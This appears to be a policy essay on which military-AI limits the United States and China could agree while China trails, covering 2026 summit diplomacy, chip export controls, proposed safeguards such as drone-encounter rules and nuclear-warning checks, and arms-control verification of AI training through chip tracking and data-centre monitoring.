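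The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay called for slower development. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, explains that the essay described the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Guo may have been objecting to that description, or to Amodei's support for chip restrictions, rather than to a slowdown. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

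Trump's refusal was more direct. In September he had already ruled out slowing down, and at APEC he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi used their meeting in Shenzhen to urge coordination on safety, which is easier to do when the other side has already refused to be bound by rules. EconoTimes contrasts the two positions, but Xi proposed no specific rule for Trump to reject.

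Trump then softened his position. After the APEC summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd reports that on 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He may have meant that safety rules are acceptable as long as they do not slow American companies. Under the weak version of the parity claim, China has the same attitude.

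Washington has been more willing to restrict American models on its own. According to the Center for American Progress, the US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of another model, while exempting Chinese open models from its review system. The United States was therefore already doing some of what Chinese television demanded. But the review system's rules are secret, so Beijing cannot easily confirm that they bind American companies.

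### The chip rules

Three or four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released new restrictions on advanced chips. They aim to stop companies headquartered in China from using such chips through data centres in third countries, according to Tseng (2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Tseng dates the release to 15 November and Reuters to 16 November.

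The United States also signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, on protecting AI supply chains from "hostile actors". The declaration does not name China, but the Chinese foreign ministry objected the next day to "exclusive groupings".

These steps put pressure on the talks. If the restrictions work, they will slow China's effort to catch up in computing power, which fits McGuire's plan to widen the gap. Chinese officials would have more reason to seek a deal soon if they expected that plan to succeed, and more reason to wait if they expected it to fail.

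Beijing went ahead with the meeting, although it had been willing to suspend nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport, which The Straits Times describes as a break with nearly five decades of precedent, and promised closer cooperation on AI. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week but left room for a settlement.

China has therefore not publicly demanded easier access to chips as a condition for talking about AI. The two principles from Chinese television do not include that demand either, although Beijing could use the first to argue that export controls are about competition, not security. Nobody has tested whether China would demand chips in return for an actual limit.

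China seems to hope that good relations will bring relief from export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best chance. The same officials handle AI and trade, so they could easily link the two. China could also retaliate, for instance with new restrictions on the rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need. But that could end the trade truce, which both sides must decide by 10 January whether to extend.

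Washington also did not offer to ease the controls in exchange for restraint. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said the Nvidia H200, a less advanced chip, remained the best China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would probably not win much restraint from China. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials who heard that would find it difficult to believe that a joint limit was not meant to preserve the lead.

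### A test that nobody set

Only an offer of a real limit could test the claim that China will not negotiate limits on military AI before it matches the United States. In 2026 the United States offered a communication channel and an exchange of testing methods, and China accepted at least the channel. Both proposals would leave China free to catch up, so its acceptance is little evidence of how it would respond to a proposal that would hold it back.

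China may have come closer to raising limits than the United States did. Besides the reported suggestion of a pause, the Chinese television broadcaster proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. Its post was not a formal offer and may have been an attempt to look reasonable before a summit. But the American response to a slowdown was to say that China would never agree, which did not test whether it would.

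The year's events fit the view that China accepts whatever leaves it free to catch up better than they fit Dodge and Hochberg's view that it wants limits in order to slow the United States. Xi's public request in Shenzhen was vague, and his government did not take the opportunity that Amodei's essay gave it to demand that American companies slow down. The United States likewise accepted only measures that would leave it free to stay ahead.

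The understanding on military AI could still prove more important than the rest. If Xi confirmed in writing that no AI system may carry out a major attack without human approval, and the two governments defined a major attack, China would have accepted a limit on conventional weapons while it was behind the United States. That would refute the strong version of the parity claim more clearly than the Lima statement did, because the PLA might one day want to use weapons forbidden by such a rule in a war over Taiwan.

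## Which limits could be agreed before parity, and what would bring China to them?

While China trails the United States, it could plausibly accept rules for encounters between drones, human checks on AI that warns of nuclear attack, and a ban on AI attacks against nuclear command systems. These would do little to slow its effort to catch up. Limits on autonomous weapons or on training frontier AI would require both countries to give up more, and a training limit would also need inspections that neither has offered.

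Several of the proposals come from a Track II dialogue (talks between scholars and former officials, without government authority) that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, says in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the members found they agreed on human control of nuclear launch, and that Biden and Xi later endorsed the same principle. The dialogue's ideas are at least close to what the two governments have accepted, though it may not have caused their 2024 statement.

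### Nuclear warning systems

The 2024 statement does not cover the software leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. In their CNAS paper, Stokes and Remler want experts from the two governments to work out what human control requires in practice. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, suggests a method in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The two sides would break nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps and look for risks at each one. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks AI may have benefits there.

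A narrower rule could require officers to confirm any AI warning of an attack with a separate sensor before acting on it. The United States would give up little, because its policy already keeps humans involved in informing the president. Nuclear uses of AI are also a lower priority at the Pentagon, according to Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). China might give up more. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles, if attacked, before incoming warheads land, and a second check would use up some of the few minutes it would have to do so.

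Neither side could detect a breach by the other, since the software runs inside closed command centres. But a government that let an unreliable program raise the alarm would mainly endanger itself, so both have a reason to comply even without inspectors.

### Encounters between drones

Stokes and Remler ask what should happen when an autonomous ship from one country collides with a ship from the other. The Pentagon and China's defence ministry signed a non-binding memorandum on safe encounters at sea in 2014 and extended it to aircraft in 2015, but its rules are largely written for crews that can answer the radio. Uncrewed craft have already caused one dispute, in December 2016, when Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. China returned it five days later.

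In the Brookings-Tsinghua paper that also contains Xiao's essay, Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, proposes a pledge for peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a plane or one ship shadows another. A human would have to authorise any use of weapons. Neither military would lose much, because neither wants a drone to start a war. Radar data could show that a drone had fired, but not whether an officer had approved the shot. Rules about visible conduct, such as a minimum distance, would be easier to check because both sides' sensors would record a violation.

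Kahl also suggests advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled weapons such as drone swarms. Satellites would probably detect a large unannounced exercise. The PLA may still object, since it uses sudden drills to pressure Taiwan and might one day use a drill to hide preparations for an attack.

### Notice of accidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September came out of talks between economic officials. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a separate hotline between the two militaries, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Either government could use the hotline to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

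The existing military hotline gives reason for doubt. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that had drifted over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Two automated cyber defences could attack each other many times in that time.

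A useful hotline would need messages that a duty officer could send without asking permission, such as "we did not order this and are investigating". China would give up some central control over what its officers say, and both countries would give up some secrecy about their failures. If one government stayed silent after an accident, the other would know it had done so only if it had noticed the accident itself.

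### Forbidden targets

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Kahl's version is stricter because it would ban both sides from using AI to interfere with nuclear command, even if a human ordered it.

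Kahl's rule would probably require the United States to give up more than China, because the United States leads in AI and could use that lead to disable a small nuclear force before it launched. China would gain some confidence that its missiles could still retaliate, which Wu considers a condition for China's interest in risk reduction. This is one of the few limits that a weaker China should want more than the United States does.

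But a violation would be hard to prove. Technicians may find an intruder in a network without learning whether a person or a program sent it, and spies may have planted the tools years earlier. A ban on entering these networks by any method would be easier to judge, but both governments would have to stop some valuable spying.

The two sides would also have to agree on what "human control" means. Jiang wants a shared definition so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The Track II teams have started on the vocabulary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) is one of two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. The glossaries help each side understand the other's terms, but a treaty would need a single text.

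### Autonomous weapons and frontier training

A ban on lethal weapons that nobody can stop after launch would deny both militaries drones that keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links. Kahl points out that it is extremely hard to tell from outside which drones or satellites use AI. Each side might therefore discover the other's breach only during a war, when the ban would matter most but be least likely to hold.

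Training limits would apply to companies as well as armies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large training runs and have inspectors check how chips are used. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada discusses a milder rule in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Each country would declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but could still train whatever it liked. This would give each country warning of the other's powerful new models.

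A cap could preserve the American lead or narrow it, depending on its design. If both countries stopped buying chips, the American lead in computing power would become permanent. If they agreed to limit the size of training runs, American companies would reach the limit first and Chinese companies could catch up. Because this second cap would help create parity, China would have a reason to accept it before parity, and the United States would have a reason to refuse.

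### The cost of being inspected

Rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when limits would save both of them money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse the inspections that could remove a rival's fear of cheating, because inspectors who can detect cheating also learn things that would help their own country win a war.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches for it. If the watcher relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when:

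δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − *k*

Here *S* is the total benefit of a deal, and *G* is how much more the cheater gains by getting the weapon than by being caught and punished. The effort to get the weapon costs *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the watcher has a chance τ of detecting it. δ is the weight both states give to the future.

With *S* at 10, *G* at 40, λ at 20 percent, *k* at 2 and δ close to 1, the deal holds if the watcher would catch an unfinished weapons programme at least half the time. If the weapon is worth 60 instead of 40, the watcher has to catch it practically every time. A government that expects frontier AI to decide the next war would put *G* very high and demand near-certain detection.

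Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but a deal also requires that inspectors not learn so much that the inspected state becomes unsafe. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself rather than hidden weapons, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was cheating, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

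Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without using inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces failed. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to military ones, so only inspectors could have verified compliance, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had become.

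The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can make limits verifiable while exposing fewer military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer places. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted missiles.

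### Why software is harder than missiles

A country can count another's missile silos by satellite without learning how to defeat the missiles. But to confirm that a drone cannot choose its own targets, an inspector would have to examine its software, and might learn how it recognises a tank. The inspector's army could then disguise its tanks. The PLA could also load different software after the inspector left, so one visit would prove little.

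In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. Daley draws on their work to compare missile silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He puts large AI data centres in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but one building may serve a chatbot company, scientists and an intelligence agency.

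Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because the information that confirms compliance can also give the other side a military advantage (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021). Daley describes a possible vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a government to share less, the remaining doubt gives opponents of the deal a reason to demand more access, and that demand increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because it can draw conclusions from scraps of data. A record of when chips broke down, for example, could reveal how reliable a country's computing would be in a war.

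How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

### What monitors could learn from chips and data centres

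Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a training limit into three tasks: making sure that known data centres obey the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory those processors need, so inspectors could follow most new chips from the factory. Tracking China's domestic chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

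Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Its search covered only large facilities and public sources, so governments could find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

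Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that China has 1.12 million of these chips. Three hidden buildings just below the satellite threshold would hold only about 3 percent of them. Yet Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a cheater could link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large training run. As training methods improve, a cheater will need fewer chips and have more places to hide them.

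Monitors would also have to learn what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence. Three are available now: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It is unclear how well they would work, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project would be taking an enormous risk. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. These need a lot more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined government.

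One of the simpler ideas is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run, which has to exchange far more. Inspectors with access to the building could install such limits with modest changes to existing technology and without reading anyone's code.

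The research on technical devices is less encouraging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the hardware mechanisms best suited to a treaty are speculative or need more development, and that those available today would be of limited use. Researchers are still adding options. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28, including some meant to uncover secret projects.

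Even a perfect record of training would reveal little about military use. Baker and colleagues think their methods could eventually help check some military limits, but the methods only cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months, far more than a drone needs to recognise a target. Once trained, a model that both countries had allowed could also help plan a military campaign, and the data centre's power meter would show only that the centre was busy.

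| Proposed limit | Main cost to China | Main cost to the United States | Could the other side see a breach? | Prospects while China trails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human checks on AI warnings of nuclear attack | Speed in launching under attack | Little beyond current policy | Almost never | Fair |
| Rules for drone encounters | Some freedom to harass | Some freedom to patrol up close | Yes, if the rules cover visible conduct | Good |
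| Notice of military AI accidents | Central control over messages | Secrecy about failures | Only if it notices the accident | Good on paper, doubtful in a crisis |
| No AI attacks on nuclear command | A wartime option | A more valuable wartime option | Sometimes | Fair |
| Ban on weapons nobody can stop | Drones that resist jamming | Drones that resist jamming | Probably not before a war | Poor |
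| Declaration of large training runs | Secrecy, and access to its chip plants | Secrecy about its lead | Large sites yes, small ones perhaps not | Poor for now |
| Equal cap on training runs | Freedom to overtake | Its lead in models | Large sites yes, small ones perhaps not | Depends mostly on Washington |

The ratings in the last column are judgements. Rapid technical change is a smaller obstacle to the first four limits than people often assume. Perry World House argues that militaries are slow to adopt new AI, so a rule agreed now would stay relevant for years even if the models changed every few months.

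### Widen the lead, or trade it

McGuire favors widening the American lead until Beijing loses hope of catching up and fears that cheating would be discovered. But even if this persuaded Beijing to accept limits, it could remove Washington's reason to sign. Daley thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. If American companies were two years ahead, Beijing would learn what to prepare for from declarations of training runs, while Washington would learn very little it needed to know.

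Tighter controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which are harder for outsiders to track than chips from a few foreign suppliers. The controls could therefore make an eventual agreement harder to verify.

A second strategy would loosen export controls in exchange for limits on military AI. Few American analysts call for this openly, but Baker and colleagues describe how part of it might work. If monitors could verify how a customer used its chips, Washington could allow sales that it now blocks and still prevent military uses. American firms would earn more, and China would get chips in return for restraint. If the chips arrived in yearly batches, China would also have a reason to keep complying.

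But China could stockpile the chips and then leave the agreement. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence, which would reduce this risk, but Beijing would probably resist running its AI on hardware that foreigners could switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including the possibility of remote shutdown.

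### Start small, or wait for a shock

Stokes and Remler, Lonergan and Sun all favour starting with measures that don't affect the balance of power. Officials would get used to working together and settle definitions that a later agreement could use. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, rivals have made arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so the two governments need not wait for the trust that Xiao wants to rebuild first.

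But small steps may lead nowhere. In the two years since the Lima statement, the two governments have not published a second rule on military AI that both confirm. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) also warns that Washington could become so attached to an arms control process that it overlooks violations and keeps honouring agreements after its rivals have stopped. Stokes and Remler acknowledge China's poor record on earlier promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but reply that talks also let American diplomats deliver firm warnings. The danger of one-sided compliance is small for a rule on drone encounters, which the United States would lose little by obeying alone, and much greater for a cap on training.

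Some expect that a crisis will be necessary, though hardly anyone recommends waiting for one. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can produce quick cooperation even between rivals. Weisiger is more doubtful. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, he writes that Cold War false alarms, when technical or human errors made people fear an imminent nuclear attack, did not obviously make governments much more open to arms control. The Cuban crisis was a public confrontation between leaders, while some of the false alarms stayed secret for years, so an AI accident that only a few officers knew about might change very little.

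A crisis would also be of little help if nobody had already built the tools to monitor limits. Daley recalls that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the system that now monitors nuclear tests. American and Chinese engineers could begin similar work on chips without committing their governments to any limit, and the work would be useful whichever strategy Washington chose.

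Political change could provide another opening. In her book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. The INF Treaty came after Gorbachev took power and Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it, and it did not require a prior change in the military balance.

### Would the United States sign?

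The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. *AI Dialogue with China*, which it published before the May summit, cites two cases in which the countries that kept to a treaty ended up worse off. After Japan left the naval treaties, the other members had fleets designed around limits Japan no longer observed. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

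The second example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is stronger. It has no inspection system, and R Street argues that an AI research programme that broke a treaty would look just like one that obeyed it. That is a good reason to refuse an unverified cap on frontier AI. The evidence from the naval treaties is more mixed, since Coe and Vaynman credit them with restraining the construction of large warships for over a decade.

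R Street's argument also has little force against rules that a country would want to follow anyway. R Street supports crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts towards consensus on military AI, which covers much of what Stokes and Remler propose. But it worries that talks will drift towards enforceable limits, while Stokes and Remler want them to lead to shared norms and standards.

The American government has so far acted much as R Street advises. It opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November, and Trump has refused to slow AI development. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The Straits Times says that responsibility for AI security is spread across several agencies in Washington, while China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons.

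While it leads, the United States would probably accept rules on conduct that its forces already follow, and reject limits that would let China catch up. It might reconsider if it began to doubt that its lead would last, or if an accident convinced its leaders that their own models were the greater danger. Until then, the United States might refuse limits on frontier AI even if China were willing to accept them.

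### Rules without either power

Other countries could agree on limits without the United States or China. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, China and Russia have not. The treaty reduced the trade in mines and made them less acceptable. For some years the United States followed most of the treaty's rules outside Korea. But in 2024 it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty.

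A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members from making, buying or hosting them. American allies that joined might refuse to let US forces operate such weapons from their territory, and Chinese manufacturers would lose some customers. The treaty would not restrain American or Chinese forces in a war over Taiwan.

Smaller countries have more leverage over frontier AI, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have companies that the chip industry can't easily replace. In theory these countries could limit sales to customers that accept monitoring, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, and the limits would give China another reason to build its own supply chain.

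Chris Meserole, who helped start the Track II dialogue, argued at the Brookings event that useful nuclear norms began between the two leading powers and then spread. Sun wants the 2024 statement to spread the same way, by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. Britain and France made a similar promise in 2022, so Russia is the important country still missing. If Washington and Beijing stay out of a wider agreement, the others could still settle definitions and test inspection methods, which the two powers could adopt later.
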